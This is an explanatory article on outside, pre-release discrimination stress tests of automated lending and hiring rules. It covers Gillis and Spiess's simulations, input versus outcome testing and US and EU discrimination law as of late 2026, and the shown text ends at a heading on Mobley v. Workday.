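# Discrimination testing of AI systems by outside parties before release

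## What a pre-release discrimination test is

In a discrimination stress test, someone runs an automated decision rule on a chosen set of people before the rule affects anyone, and checks whether its results differ between groups, such as races, sexes or age bands, by more than a set tolerance. For example, a mortgage lender might give a regulator its new formula for setting interest rates. The regulator runs the formula on a fixed file of applicants, which records their incomes, credit scores, race and sex, and compares the rates for each group. If the gap is too wide, the lender has to justify it or change the formula before charging customers.

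A decision rule is the fixed mapping from a person's data to a score, price or decision. Its result in a discrimination test depends on both the rule and the file of people's data used to test it. Suppose a lender charges 6 per cent interest, plus one percentage point for anyone with a credit score below 650. In the regulator's file, 40 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B fall below 650, so group A pays 6.4 per cent on average and group B pays 6.2 per cent. A regulator with a tolerance of 0.1 points would fail the rule because the gap is 0.2 points. On a different file, where 30 per cent of each group fall below 650, the same rule produces no gap.

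### Why a rule can be tested and a loan officer cannot

A loan officer may decide the same case differently next week, and the only prices on record are for people who applied. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2018), the working paper that named the discrimination stress test, describes how these limits affected a series of American lawsuits from around 2008. Borrowers argued that mortgage brokers had charged Black and Hispanic customers more than the lender's base rate could explain. Nobody had a record of how the brokers reached their prices, so the lawsuits challenged the lenders' policy of giving brokers discretion rather than the individual pricing decisions.

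Gillis and Spiess point out in *Big Data and Discrimination* (University of Chicago Law Review, 2019) that a regulator can apply a pricing rule to "any population, real or theoretical" and see the prices before any customer does. Spiess told Savchuk (2019), in *Big Data and Racial Bias*, that nobody could test a human decision-maker this way, because the same person might act differently the next time. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) notes that reading the code is no substitute for running it, and adds the condition that firms must store the parts of an algorithm, including its training data, and open them to examination.

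The argument holds only if the rule stays the same. If the lender retrains its model a month later, the regulator has tested a rule that no longer exists. Many language models also pick their words partly at random, so a tester has to submit each case several times to learn what the model tends to do.

### The comparison with bank stress tests

Gillis and Spiess took the name from banking. Since 2009, American regulators have made large banks show how they would fare in an imaginary recession, which the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, specifies. Its 2026 scenario had unemployment peaking at 10 per cent, house prices falling by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices by 39 per cent, according to regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026). Each bank must predict its losses and revenue under those conditions and report the results.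 The Federal Reserve uses the results, in part, to set how much capital large banks must hold against losses.

In a discrimination stress test, the file of applicants takes the place of the recession. The regulator chooses the file and uses the same one for every lender. If each lender were judged on its own past customers, a difference between two lenders might come from their rules or only from who had applied to them. A common file rules out the second explanation. US mortgage lenders have to record applicants' race, but other lenders have no equivalent duty, and a regulator's file allows them to be tested without collecting that data.

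Other parts of the analogy are weaker. A bank stress test forecasts how loans would behave in a recession that may never come, whereas a discrimination stress test computes the prices the rule actually gives to the people in the file, who may not resemble the people who will apply. The Federal Reserve also has a procedure for turning projected losses into a capital requirement, while Gillis and Spiess leave the tolerance for a price gap to the regulator, and American regulators have been slow to name one. In *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), an interview study with 35 people who work on or around discrimination testing in US finance, a lawyer in the lending industry said there was still "no concrete, crispy, guidance". As a possible benefit of passing, Gillis and Spiess pointed to the no-action letter, in which a regulator declares that it does not intend to take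 action against a firm for a certain period. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer credit, had sent one to the online lender Upstart in 2017. Savchuk reports that Gillis and Spiess also imagined a government clearinghouse that would certify algorithms.

Gillis and Spiess also wanted the regulator to keep its file confidential, so that lenders could not build a rule that looks fair only on that file. They cited the Federal Reserve's practice in its stress tests, and a textbook that described it as "keeping its models cloaked" to stop banks gaming the test. The Federal Reserve has since moved towards disclosure. In October 2025 it proposed to publish its models every year, including the equations and coefficients, and to invite comment on the scenarios (Federal Reserve, 2025). *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell,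 2026) reported that the board approved the reforms by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. Michael Barr, who co-wrote the textbook, cast the only vote against and warned that the change would significantly weaken the tests, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*.

So the banking precedent for a secret file is weaker than it was in 2018, but the reason for keeping the file secret has not weakened. If anything, that reason is stronger for lending rules than for banks, because a bank that knows the scenario has to change what it owns to look safer, while a lender that knows the file only has to retrain a model.

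### The legal and statistical terms

A protected characteristic is a trait that the law restricts as a basis for treating people differently. In American credit law, these traits include race, sex, age, religion, national origin and marital status.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of such a trait, as when a pricing rule uses race as an input. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms a protected group more than others without sufficient justification; European law has a rough counterpart in indirect discrimination. Courts assess disparate impact in three steps, which *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) calls a burden-shifting test. First, the complainant must show that the practice produces unequal results. The firm may then respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The complaint can still succeed if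 another practice would meet that need with less disparity. The invented rule above involves no disparate treatment, because it does not use applicants' group membership. It may well have a disparate impact, and whether that is unlawful depends on how well the 650 cut-off predicts default and whether another rule would serve the same purpose with a smaller gap.

This second doctrine is now in dispute for credit. The CFPB announced in April 2026 that it would stop using disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that two organisations sued over the change in October.

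A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, from which someone can infer a protected characteristic. Neighbourhood, for example, often reveals race. Lenders look for proxies one variable at a time. A regulator told Black and colleagues about lists that mark variables red if they may not enter a model, yellow if they need more analysis and green if they have a clear link to credit. Combinations are harder to control. In a simulation by Gillis and Spiess, a gap in predicted default between racial groups persisted after they removed race and the ten variables most correlated with it. Proxies matter under both doctrines, since Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains that the new CFPB rule still forbids lenders from intentionally using neutral criteria as stand-ins for a protected trait.

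People are similarly situated if they are alike in the characteristics that the law or the tester accepts as grounds for different results. The choice of grounds can determine the result of a test. If the tester compares only applicants with equal credit scores, the invented rule shows no gap. Gillis and Spiess observe that a tester is less likely to find disparity when the list of accepted grounds is longer. If everything that helps to predict default counts as a ground, no algorithm could fail the test. Gillis and Spiess regard the list as a moral and political choice for lawmakers and regulators, and statistics alone seem unable to settle it.

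For yes-or-no decisions, the basic measure is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable decision. Suppose the lender refused everyone with a score below 650 instead of charging them more. The selection rates would be 60 per cent for group A and 80 per cent for group B. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives an impact ratio of 0.75, just under the four-fifths (0.8) threshold that US employment regulators use as a rule of thumb.

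The test population is the set of real, altered or invented people on whom the tester runs the system. Litigants disputed the choice of population in court long before software was involved. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) gives the example of an organisation that serves Brooklyn but draws applicants from all of New York City. Either Brooklyn or the whole city could be the right population for comparison, and some claims have failed because the plaintiffs chose too broad a population.

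### Three kinds of test

In a paired test, the tester submits two cases that differ only in a signal of a protected characteristic, such as a name, to see whether that characteristic changes the result. The method comes from investigations of landlords and employers. *Can everyday AI be ethical* (2018), a French study, calls it the most effective way to prove individual discrimination and often the only one, even though it is hard to reconcile with the legal principle that evidence be gathered fairly. Changing the signal is trivial in software, and the study describes a program called Themis that automates it by exchanging the values for sex or ethnic origin in a set of test cases and running them all again.

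A population test checks whether groups fare differently overall. The regulator with the file of mortgage applicants is running this kind of test, which Gillis and Spiess call a discrimination stress test.

Paired and population tests can disagree in either direction. The invented rule passes a paired test because changing an applicant's group changes nothing, but the population test finds the gap of 0.2 points. If the lender then adds a surcharge of 0.2 points for every member of group B, both groups pay 6.4 per cent on average and the population test finds no gap, but every pair differs by 0.2 points. A tester will usually want pairs to check for disparate treatment and needs a population to check for disparate impact.

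In an adversarial test, the tester tries to provoke the system into discriminatory output by choosing cases that are likely to go wrong. *Measuring and signing fairness as performance under multiple stakeholder distributions* (Lopez-Paz, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar idea, but uses the term "stress tests" in a wider sense. Different parties assemble sets of examples that reflect their own interests, and a system passes if it reaches a preset score on each set. The paper's list of known failures suggests what these sets might contain, such as photographs of Asian people with open eyes, whom a Nikon camera marked as blinking, or the CVs of highly qualified women, whom an Amazon recruitment system passed over. An adversarial test is good at proving that a failure can happen, but it gives little idea of how often it would happen in ordinary use, because most users don't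 try to provoke failures.

### Who tests, and before what

An outside tester is a regulator, auditor, researcher, journalist or member of the public who tests a system without having built it or planning to sell or use it. Lopez-Paz and colleagues would add activists and expert witnesses in court. This definition excludes companies' own teams, which do most of this testing today. Every regulated lender that Black and colleagues heard about had such a team, which screens variables for proxies and puts the riskiest models through a disparate-impact review. Government examiners also visit lenders to look for evidence of discrimination, and a lender's documents help show that it has checked its models, or "done our homework", as one lawyer put it. Most industries face less scrutiny. The federal agency that handles job discrimination, for example, acts almost entirely on complaints, so it tends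 to step in after the harm has occurred.

"Release" here includes a first launch, a major update (because a changed rule needs a new test), and a customer's adoption of a system that someone else built. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) separates providers, who make a general-purpose model available, from deployers, who build it into a product or use it internally. A provider cannot foresee every use, but a bank that plans to sort loan applications with a chatbot model knows exactly what it wants from the model and roughly who will apply. Even if the model has been public for a year, the bank's adoption is the last chance to test it before it affects those applicants.

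An outside tester's work then runs roughly in this order, though a bad result can send it back a step or two:

1. Settle the legal question: which characteristics matter, under which law, and whether the concern is different treatment or different results.
2. Get access to the unreleased system, or make do with a public version, meaning a model that anyone can query or download and that is related to the unreleased one but not necessarily identical.
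3. Choose the test population and decide who counts as similarly situated.
4. Run the system and measure the gap against a tolerance fixed in advance.
5. Compare candidate versions in search of a less discriminatory alternative, one that serves the same business purpose with a smaller gap. Test the winner again on fresh cases, because a developer can adjust a model until it looks fair on the test data and is no fairer to anyone new, a fault called overfitting the test.
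6. Have other people check or repeat the result, possibly a crowd of paid or volunteer testers.

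## Testing what goes into a model or what comes out

Before running any tests, an outside tester has to decide what would count as evidence of discrimination. Gillis and Spiess name three places to look: the data that go into a decision rule, how the firm arrived at the rule, and the prices or decisions that come out.

The simplest test checks the inputs. The tester reads the list of variables and fails the decision rule if the list includes race. The tester needs no test population and can do this before anyone trains a model. A software developer can leave race out, and a regulator can confirm this, whereas a mortgage broker who meets customers in person cannot avoid seeing their race.

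A test of process looks for the choice that produced a gap between groups. American courts have pushed plaintiffs to do the same. In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court said that plaintiffs cannot rely on a statistical disparity alone and must point to a policy that caused it. The tester therefore needs the training data, a record of how the developer built the model, and a way to trace a gap back to its cause.

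A test of outcomes is the discrimination stress test itself, and the tester does not have to understand the model's workings to run it.

Gillis and Spiess use a simulation to argue that machine learning undermines tests of inputs and makes tests of process much harder, so regulators should rely more on tests of outcomes.

### The Boston simulation

The simulation starts from 1990 mortgage applications from the Boston area, which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston supplemented with a follow-up survey. The data include whether lenders approved each application, but not whether borrowers repaid. Gillis and Spiess therefore simulated defaults, estimating each applicant's risk from the approval decisions and scaling the results to realistic overall default rates. They trained their models on 2,000 simulated clients, with about 50 variables each, and tested them on 2,000 new clients from the same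 source.

Their first model was a random forest, an algorithm that combines the predictions of many decision trees. With race among the inputs, it predicted different default rates for white, Black and Hispanic applicants. When they removed race and retrained the model, much of the difference remained. They then also removed the ten variables most strongly correlated with race. The gap shrank but did not disappear, because the remaining variables together carried much of the same information.

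Gillis and Spiess warn that their figures illustrate problems of method and are not findings about real lending. Their set-up also favours the result, because they assumed that race had no direct effect on default once the other characteristics were known, so removing race was unlikely to change the model much. The simulated defaults derive from lenders' decisions in 1990, and any bias in those decisions could have carried over. The simulation shows that removing race can fail to close a gap, but not how often this happens or how large the remaining gap tends to be. For evidence from actual loans, Gillis and Spiess point to *Predictably Unequal?* (2018) by Andreas Fuster and colleagues, who also found that excluding race had a limited effect.

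Gillis and Spiess examined process with a lasso, a form of regression that penalises large weights and so drops many variables. They drew ten samples from the same simulated population and fitted the lasso to each, with more than eighty yes-or-no variables available. It selected a few variables consistently, but the lists otherwise showed little pattern. The predictions varied much less. Gillis and Spiess plotted them by group for the first three samples, and the gaps between groups looked similar.

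Overlap between variables explains the instability. Suppose that years in the same job and years at the same address carry nearly the same information about default. A slightly different sample can make the lasso select one instead of the other, with hardly any effect on its predictions. Testers reading different models might then blame a racial gap on job tenure or on housing, and none of them would have found the kind of cause a court wants. Gillis and Spiess acknowledge that models fitted to different samples still disagree about some people, so an applicant's price can depend on which sample the lender drew, even if the group averages barely move.

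### How removing race can widen a gap

Leaving race out of a model's inputs can also widen racial disparities. *The Input Fallacy* (Gillis, 2022) shows this with a simulated lender that judges borrowers by whether they went to college.

In a hypothetical example, a lender has two groups of 100 borrowers. Each group has 50 careful people, who default 5 per cent of the time, and 50 careless people, who default 15 per cent of the time, so both groups default at 10 per cent overall. The lender knows only who went to college, not who is careful. In group A, 40 careful and 10 careless people went. Colleges discriminated against group B and admitted half as many of each, 20 careful people and 5 careless ones.

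| | Actual default rate, group A | Actual default rate, group B | Prediction by a model without group membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went to college | 7% (50 people) | 7% (25 people) | 7% for everyone |
| Did not go | 13% (50 people) | 11% (75 people) | 11.8% for everyone |
| Whole group | 10% | 10% | 9.4% for A, 10.6% for B |

People in group B who did not go to college are better risks than their counterparts in group A, because colleges turned away so many careful people from group B. A model without group membership has to give both the same score. Group B has more people who did not go to college, so the model predicts a higher risk for group B, and the lender charges it more although the two groups default equally often. A model that includes group membership can score these people separately by group, and it predicts a 10 per cent default risk for each group overall.

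*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* describes the same problem in college admissions. If teachers write weaker letters for students of one race, those students may later earn better grades than their letters suggest. Only a model with data on race can detect and correct for this.

Including a protected characteristic can also widen the gap, and probably will if the characteristic is directly related to default, as age may be. Gillis concludes that nobody can tell in advance whether the gap will widen or narrow, so somebody has to build the model with and without the characteristic and compare the two. Scholars disagree about whether a lender may then lawfully use the version that includes race.

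### The case against policing inputs

Gillis uses the term "input fallacy" for the belief that one can prevent a model from discriminating by controlling its inputs. Goldman Sachs relied on this belief in 2019 when it said that its algorithms "do not know your gender". The bank was responding to a complaint that a man had received a credit line twenty times higher than his wife's.

To show how little it proves to leave protected characteristics out of a model's inputs, Gillis tried to predict them from the rest of the Boston mortgage data. On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.84 for whether an applicant was older than the local median and 0.9 for marital status. Both are recorded facts about the applicants, so this result does not depend on the simulated defaults. The file holds mostly traditional lending variables, and Gillis expects shopping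 histories or social media data to reveal more. The exercise shows that a model could reconstruct someone's age, but not that a model trained to predict default would do so.

To ban proxies too, regulators would need to define them. If a proxy is anything that correlates strongly with a protected characteristic, the ban would cover many of the variables that lenders have always used. If it is a variable with no other predictive value, the ban might not cover even postcodes, because they also reflect local house prices. Gillis adds that intuition is a poor guide to which variables matter, and reports that the ordinary mortgage variables predicted whether a borrower was Black better than postal areas did. The article's printed scores contradict this, with 0.86 for postal areas and 0.79 for the mortgage variables. The two scores are probably swapped, because Gillis describes the accuracy curve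 for the mortgage variables as higher almost throughout, but the comparison is weak evidence for the claim.

A stricter response is to let companies use only variables that a regulator has approved in advance, as the legal scholars Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz have suggested for insurance. Gillis has several objections. If the aim is to admit only variables that predict default, an algorithm can identify them better than a committee can. A list of traditional variables such as income and credit scores would shut out people with thin credit files, who are disproportionately Black and Hispanic, even though a record of paying rent on time might have shown that some of them were good risks. The approved variables can also still act as proxies for protected characteristics.

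Gillis also found that restricting the simulated lender to a few traditional inputs made its predictions less accurate and bunched them around the average. The racial gap shrinks when a developer removes variables partly because the model becomes worse at distinguishing between borrowers in general. A lender that cannot distinguish good risks from bad may refuse a whole category of borrowers, so a smaller gap in predicted risk does not necessarily mean that more people in the disadvantaged group get loans.

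Gillis would instead let lenders choose their inputs and algorithm freely, and have the regulator judge only the resulting prices in a discrimination stress test. The regulator could ask whether similarly situated borrowers pay the same. Someone would still have to list which differences between borrowers count, but unlike with an approved list of inputs, the lender could use a variable that is not on the list, such as rent payments, as long as the resulting price gap stayed within the tolerance.

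The regulator could also ask whether the new rule widens or narrows the gap compared with a baseline, such as traditional credit pricing. This avoids holding an algorithm to a standard that existing lenders have never met. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved towards such a comparison with Upstart, the online lender that held its no-action letter. In 2019 the bureau reported that Upstart's model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower. Upstart ran the analysis itself, against a hypothetical competitor, and neither figure measures a gap between groups. A lender could approve more people of every race and still widen the gap between races. Gillis also concedes that a baseline fixed at current practice would be a low standard, and recommends raising it over time.

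### The case for policing inputs

Robert Bartlett, Adair Morse, Nancy Wallace and Richard Stanton set out a more exact method of testing inputs in *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* (2020). Their input accountability test starts from a target the firm may legitimately care about, such as creditworthiness. The tester splits each input into the part that predicts the target and the part left over. If the leftover part correlates with a protected characteristic, the firm is not allowed to use the input.

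Suppose a warehouse needs workers who can lift heavy boxes, and screens applicants by height. Taller people are stronger on average, so height does help predict who can lift the boxes. But among applicants who can lift the same weight, the women are shorter than the men. The part of height that is unrelated to lifting ability therefore tracks sex, so the warehouse has to stop screening by height and test lifting instead. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 1977 about Alabama's height and weight requirements for prison guards, saying that if the job needed strength, the state could measure strength.

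The test has several advantages. It rules out the defence that anything predictive is fair, which would let the warehouse turn away strong, short women because height predicts strength on average. A developer can apply it before building the model and learn which variable to replace, whereas a failed outcome test shows a gap without explaining it. It also fits the courts' requirement to identify a specific policy that caused the harm.

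Gillis doubts that the test is workable for lending. Income, debt and credit scores all measure creditworthiness imperfectly, and their errors probably correlate with race, so a strict version of the test might forbid lenders to tailor prices at all. Defenders could add a tolerance, as outcome tests do, and ignore small remaining correlations. That would make the test less strict, but it would still examine inputs one at a time, and in the Boston simulation the problem came from many variables acting together. The tester also has to measure the target. A warehouse can ask every applicant to lift a box, but a lender can only learn whether people default if it lends to them.

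In earlier work, Bartlett and colleagues suggested another way to decide which inputs are legitimate. They would build an economic model of how people repay loans, based on debts, borrowing costs, income, wealth and living expenses, and accept variables that correlate with race only as far as they relate to that model. Gillis replies that nobody knows the true model. For example, research on small loans in developing countries suggests that borrowers default less when they have to repay in public, because their reputation is at stake. If an economic model leaves out something that matters more in minority communities, relying on it could increase bias.

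One weakness of outcome tests is that they encourage developers to think about race. A lender that must keep its racial price gap below 0.1 points has good reason to check each draft of its model by race and to discard drafts based on the results. That may itself be disparate treatment. The city of New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few minority candidates had done well, and in 2009 the Supreme Court ruled that the city had discriminated against the candidates who passed. Mark MacCarthy, a scholar of technology policy, reads the case law as suggesting that courts would apply their strictest scrutiny to an algorithm that uses group variables, even if the purpose was to reduce disparities. The legal scholar Jason Bent, however, argues that voluntary affirmative action by algorithm should survive a legal challenge, and Deborah Hellman argues that it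 may be lawful to consider separately, for each group, which inputs are predictive.

The objection is much weaker when applied to the tester, because a regulator or journalist who compares prices by race does not change anyone's price. The difficulty begins when the developer responds to the results. One compromise, which Gillis and Spiess trace to work by Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor and by Indrė Žliobaitė and Bart Custers, is to use the protected characteristic while training the model but not as an input to the final rule. This can keep other variables from standing in for race. It would not help group B in the college example, though, because everyone with the same education would still get the same score.

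### Looking for causes

Much of the dispute is about whether anyone can identify what caused a gap. Gillis thinks machine learning makes this impossible because it finds correlations. A model may predict default from the type of phone a borrower owns, but buying a different phone probably wouldn't make the borrower more likely to repay.

Anyone who can run a lending model can change one field in a loan application, run the model again and see exactly how the output changes. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* bases its argument on such experiments. It distinguishes the screener, the rule that scores applicants, from the trainer, the procedure that produces the screener from past data. If the firm has kept records of the outcome the trainer had to predict, the inputs it could use and the examples it learned from, an investigator can ask whether a gap between groups comes from one of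 these choices, from a screener that predicts badly, or from differences that arose elsewhere, for example in schooling.

If a company has given its saleswomen poorer territories for years and then trains a hiring model to predict sales revenue, the model will score women lower. A list of the model's variables would not reveal why, and the list might change if the model were trained on another sample. The company's choice to predict revenue would stay the same. Gillis and Spiess accept that investigators can sometimes identify such choices, so their lasso experiment counts against reading a model's variables, but not against examining how people built it.

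Finding the cause by removing inputs is harder. If two variables carry the same information, removing only one leaves the gap unchanged, and an investigator might wrongly conclude that neither contributes to it. The investigator has to test removing them together, and with fifty variables there are 1,225 possible pairs.

Alice Xiang, in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), observes that most technical methods for reducing bias use protected characteristics, while the law prefers decisions that ignore them. She looks to causal inference for common ground, since courts already ask whether race caused a decision. She argues that the simple rule against classifying people by race hides a long history of distinguishing benign uses from malicious ones. A tester who takes a causal approach has to consider how race affects loan decisions through other factors,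 such as where people live or which schools they attended, and which of those effects are discriminatory. Data on applicants cannot settle this alone, so the tester also needs assumptions about how society works, and a lender can dispute those as easily as it can dispute the definition of "similarly situated".

In *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021), Laura Blattner, Scott Nelson and Jann Spiess model a regulator who can learn only a limited amount about a lender's complicated model. They find that permitting only models simple enough to understand completely is wasteful if good predictions require complexity and the lender's interests are not too far from the regulator's. The regulator can instead ask for a simplified explanation of a complex model. Most explanation tools describe a model's average behaviour, but Blattner, Nelson and Spiess find that regulators do better with tools aimed at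 their specific concern, such as a racial disparity. An application to consumer lending supports this.

Suppose income, debt and credit score account for most of the variation in a lender's prices, but a fourth variable accounts for most of the price gap between Black and white borrowers. A summary that lists only the three variables that most affect prices would omit the one the regulator needs. The regulator should therefore ask which variables explain the gap.

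### What this means for the design of a test

Whichever view a tester takes, the test file has to contain race and every input that the rule uses. A lender that scores people on their phones and shopping habits cannot run its rule on a file of mortgage applications, so someone has to collect the missing data for people whose race is known. Filling in average values instead would hide the correlations that the test is meant to find. The results also depend on who is in the file. Gillis and Spiess found that the same rule produced different gaps for urban and rural applicants.

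Before seeing any results, the tester should decide which factors, such as credit scores, are accepted grounds for different treatment. The tester should then report the gap between groups both with and without adjusting for those factors, because readers will want the adjusted gap if they consider credit scores fair and the unadjusted gap if they consider them biased.

If the developer cooperates, retraining the model is worth the expense. The tester can ask for versions with race, without race and without the suspected proxies, and compare the gap and accuracy of each. Training the same version on several samples shows whether a gap is typical of the method or results from one unusual sample. The developer should also provide the training data and a written statement of what the model predicts and why, because an unsuitable target can produce a gap that changing the inputs won't fix.

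An outsider who can only submit cases can measure outcomes and change one field at a time, but cannot retrain the model or examine the target it was trained to predict. The tester also may not know all the inputs. A loan application form without a question about race shows only what the applicant told the lender, who may add data from a credit bureau or a marketing company after receiving it.

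## What discrimination law now asks a test to show

In American law, a gap between groups is not enough on its own to win a discrimination claim. The outcome also depends on which law covers the decision, how well the firm can justify its rule and, since 2026, who is suing. Federal agencies have largely stopped bringing disparate-impact cases, but private plaintiffs and states can still bring them under several laws.

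### A disparate-impact claim, step by step

Employment law has the most developed version of the claim. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a power company that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with performing the jobs well, and both excluded Black applicants more often than white ones. In 1991, Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) lists the three steps of a claim, though the Justice Department otherwise uses the opinion to try to narrow the doctrine.

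Suppose a retailer is about to buy a program that scores CVs and rejects everyone below 70. An outside tester runs it on the CVs of 500 men and 500 women. Sixty per cent of the men and 42 per cent of the women pass.

The plaintiff first has to show that a particular practice causes the disparity. The Supreme Court required this of job applicants and workers in a 1989 case about an Alaskan salmon cannery. A pre-release test is good evidence on this point because the tester runs the program without recruiters or interviewers, so they cannot have caused the 18-point gap. The test is weaker evidence that the retailer's own applicants will face the same gap, since they may not resemble the people in the test. A plaintiff would therefore also want the retailer's hiring records once they exist.

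The retailer might object that the plaintiff has to say which part of the program is at fault. Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if the plaintiff shows that nobody can separate its parts for analysis. That could help plaintiffs who challenge machine-learning models, in which many variables act together, but a tester with enough access can sometimes separate the variables' effects. Suppose the tester switches off the program's penalty for career breaks, and the pass rates become 58 per cent for men and 54 per cent for women. The plaintiff can then identify the penalty as the cause of most of the gap.

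The employer then has to demonstrate that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Pass rates can't show this, so the retailer needs evidence that people with higher scores do better work. It could look for that evidence by scoring the old CVs of its current staff and comparing the scores with their sales. Under federal guidelines from 1978, an employer can validate a hiring test by showing that scores correlate with performance, that the test samples the work itself, or that it measures traits the job requires. An outside tester seldom has performance records, so this evidence usually has to come from the employer. The tester can still check whether the employer validated the version it is about to use, and whether the scores predict performance as well for women as for men.

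If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparity. The version without the career-break penalty would qualify if it predicts sales as well as the original. Testing before release helps here because an employer must be offered an alternative before it can refuse it. If the tester sends the retailer a dated report describing that version, and the retailer launches the original anyway, a later plaintiff has evidence of the refusal.

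### Disparate treatment and European law

In a disparate-treatment case, a paired test comes close to direct proof when the protected characteristic is an input to the system. If changing only an applicant's recorded sex lowers the score, the system is using sex to calculate it.

A gap in a population test is much weaker evidence of intent. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), which concerned a hiring preference for veterans that mostly benefited men, the Supreme Court distinguished acting because of an effect from acting in spite of it. A developer who learns of a gap and releases the system anyway knew about the gap but did not necessarily want it. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that statistics can help prove intent, and that refusing an equally good alternative can support a strong inference that the stated business reason is a pretext. Finding such an alternative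 is therefore useful for both disparate treatment and disparate impact claims.

European law separates direct from indirect discrimination in a similar way. Under the EU's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral practice "would put" people of a racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The conditional wording suits a pre-release test because it covers harm that has not happened yet. Because the practice must be necessary, a firm will have to explain why a version that a tester found to have a smaller gap between groups would not achieve its aim.

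EU directives prohibit race discrimination in both employment and access to services, but age discrimination only in employment, so a claim about an age gap in loan prices would have to be based on national law.

### The law in late 2026

| Law | Theory of liability | What a test must show | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title VII (employment) | Disparate treatment and disparate impact | For impact, a gap with an identified cause, plus a poor business reason or an equally good alternative | Statute unchanged; private suits continue, but federal agencies have dropped impact claims |
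| Age Discrimination in Employment Act | Both, though courts disagree about impact claims by job applicants | For impact, an age gap that no reasonable factor other than age explains | Private suits continue |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Disparate treatment; impact in dispute | Use of a protected characteristic, or deliberate use of a proxy; a gap alone is enough to start a claim only if courts reject the new rule | Rule against impact claims took effect on 21 July 2026; opponents have challenged it in court |
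| Fair Housing Act (includes mortgages) | Both | For impact, a gap that a specific policy causes, and a better alternative if the policy has a valid purpose | Supreme Court accepted impact claims in 2015; the housing department proposed deleting its own rules in January 2026 |
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | None for discrimination, in the commission's current view | Nothing, as the commission no longer brings these claims | Policy changed on 7 August 2026 |
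| Colorado SB 26-189 | Notice and record-keeping duties, alongside existing discrimination law | No duty to test | Applies from 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
| State civil-rights law in California, Illinois and New Jersey | Both | For impact, a gap without sufficient justification | In force |
| EU equality directives | Direct and indirect discrimination | For indirect discrimination, a particular disadvantage without proportionate justification | In force through national law |
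| EU AI Act | Duties for high-risk systems | That the provider has examined its data for bias | Most high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 |

The federal changes follow an executive order of April 2025, which told agencies to "deprioritize" disparate-impact enforcement. The CFPB's new rule, published on 22 April 2026, deletes the "effects test", another name for disparate impact, from Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) notes that this is the first such change in the law's nearly fifty years, and that the bureau adopted the rule as proposed even though most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed it.

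The National Fair Housing Alliance, an advocacy group, sued to block the rule in May, according to WRE News' *National Fair Housing Alliance Sues CFPB* (2026). A court could decide that the act covers disparate impact despite the regulation, because the Supreme Court told judges in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) to stop deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. For the same reason, the court would not have to defer to the bureau's older, broader reading.

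The CFPB rule matters less for mortgages than for other loans, because the Fair Housing Act also covers the financing of homes. That act prohibits discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status and national origin, according to HUD (2026), the federal housing department. If a tester finds a racial gap in mortgage prices, it can still support a disparate-impact claim under that act. A federal disparate-impact claim over the same gap in car loans, or over an age gap in mortgages, depends on how courts interpret the credit act. HUD has proposed to remove its own disparate-impact regulations, but it cannot overturn the 2015 Supreme Court decision that allows such claims under the Fair Housing Act.

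The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has brought disparate-impact claims under the credit act and "unfair discrimination" claims under its general power over unfair business practices. Its *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* abandons both, on the ground that Congress never authorised them. The FTC will still sue lenders for disparate treatment.

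In its opinion of 9 June 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel declared the federal guidelines on hiring tests unconstitutional. The office would keep the three steps of a claim but make each one harder for plaintiffs. Employers would only need to show that a practice was a rational way to serve a valid business purpose, and the office presumes that aptitude tests and background checks meet that standard. A plaintiff's alternative would have to be equally effective and no more costly, and the plaintiff would lose if either point was reasonably debatable. Under this opinion, the retailer would probably meet the second step with little more than a plausible explanation of why CV scores matter. The tester would then need strong proof that the alternative predicted sales just as well.

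The law firm Epstein Becker Green points out that the opinion binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, which requested it. *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (Zheliabovskii, 2026) adds that private plaintiffs can still sue. The opinion also does not address age discrimination, because the Constitution treats age differently from race.

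### Private lawsuits and *Mobley v. Workday*

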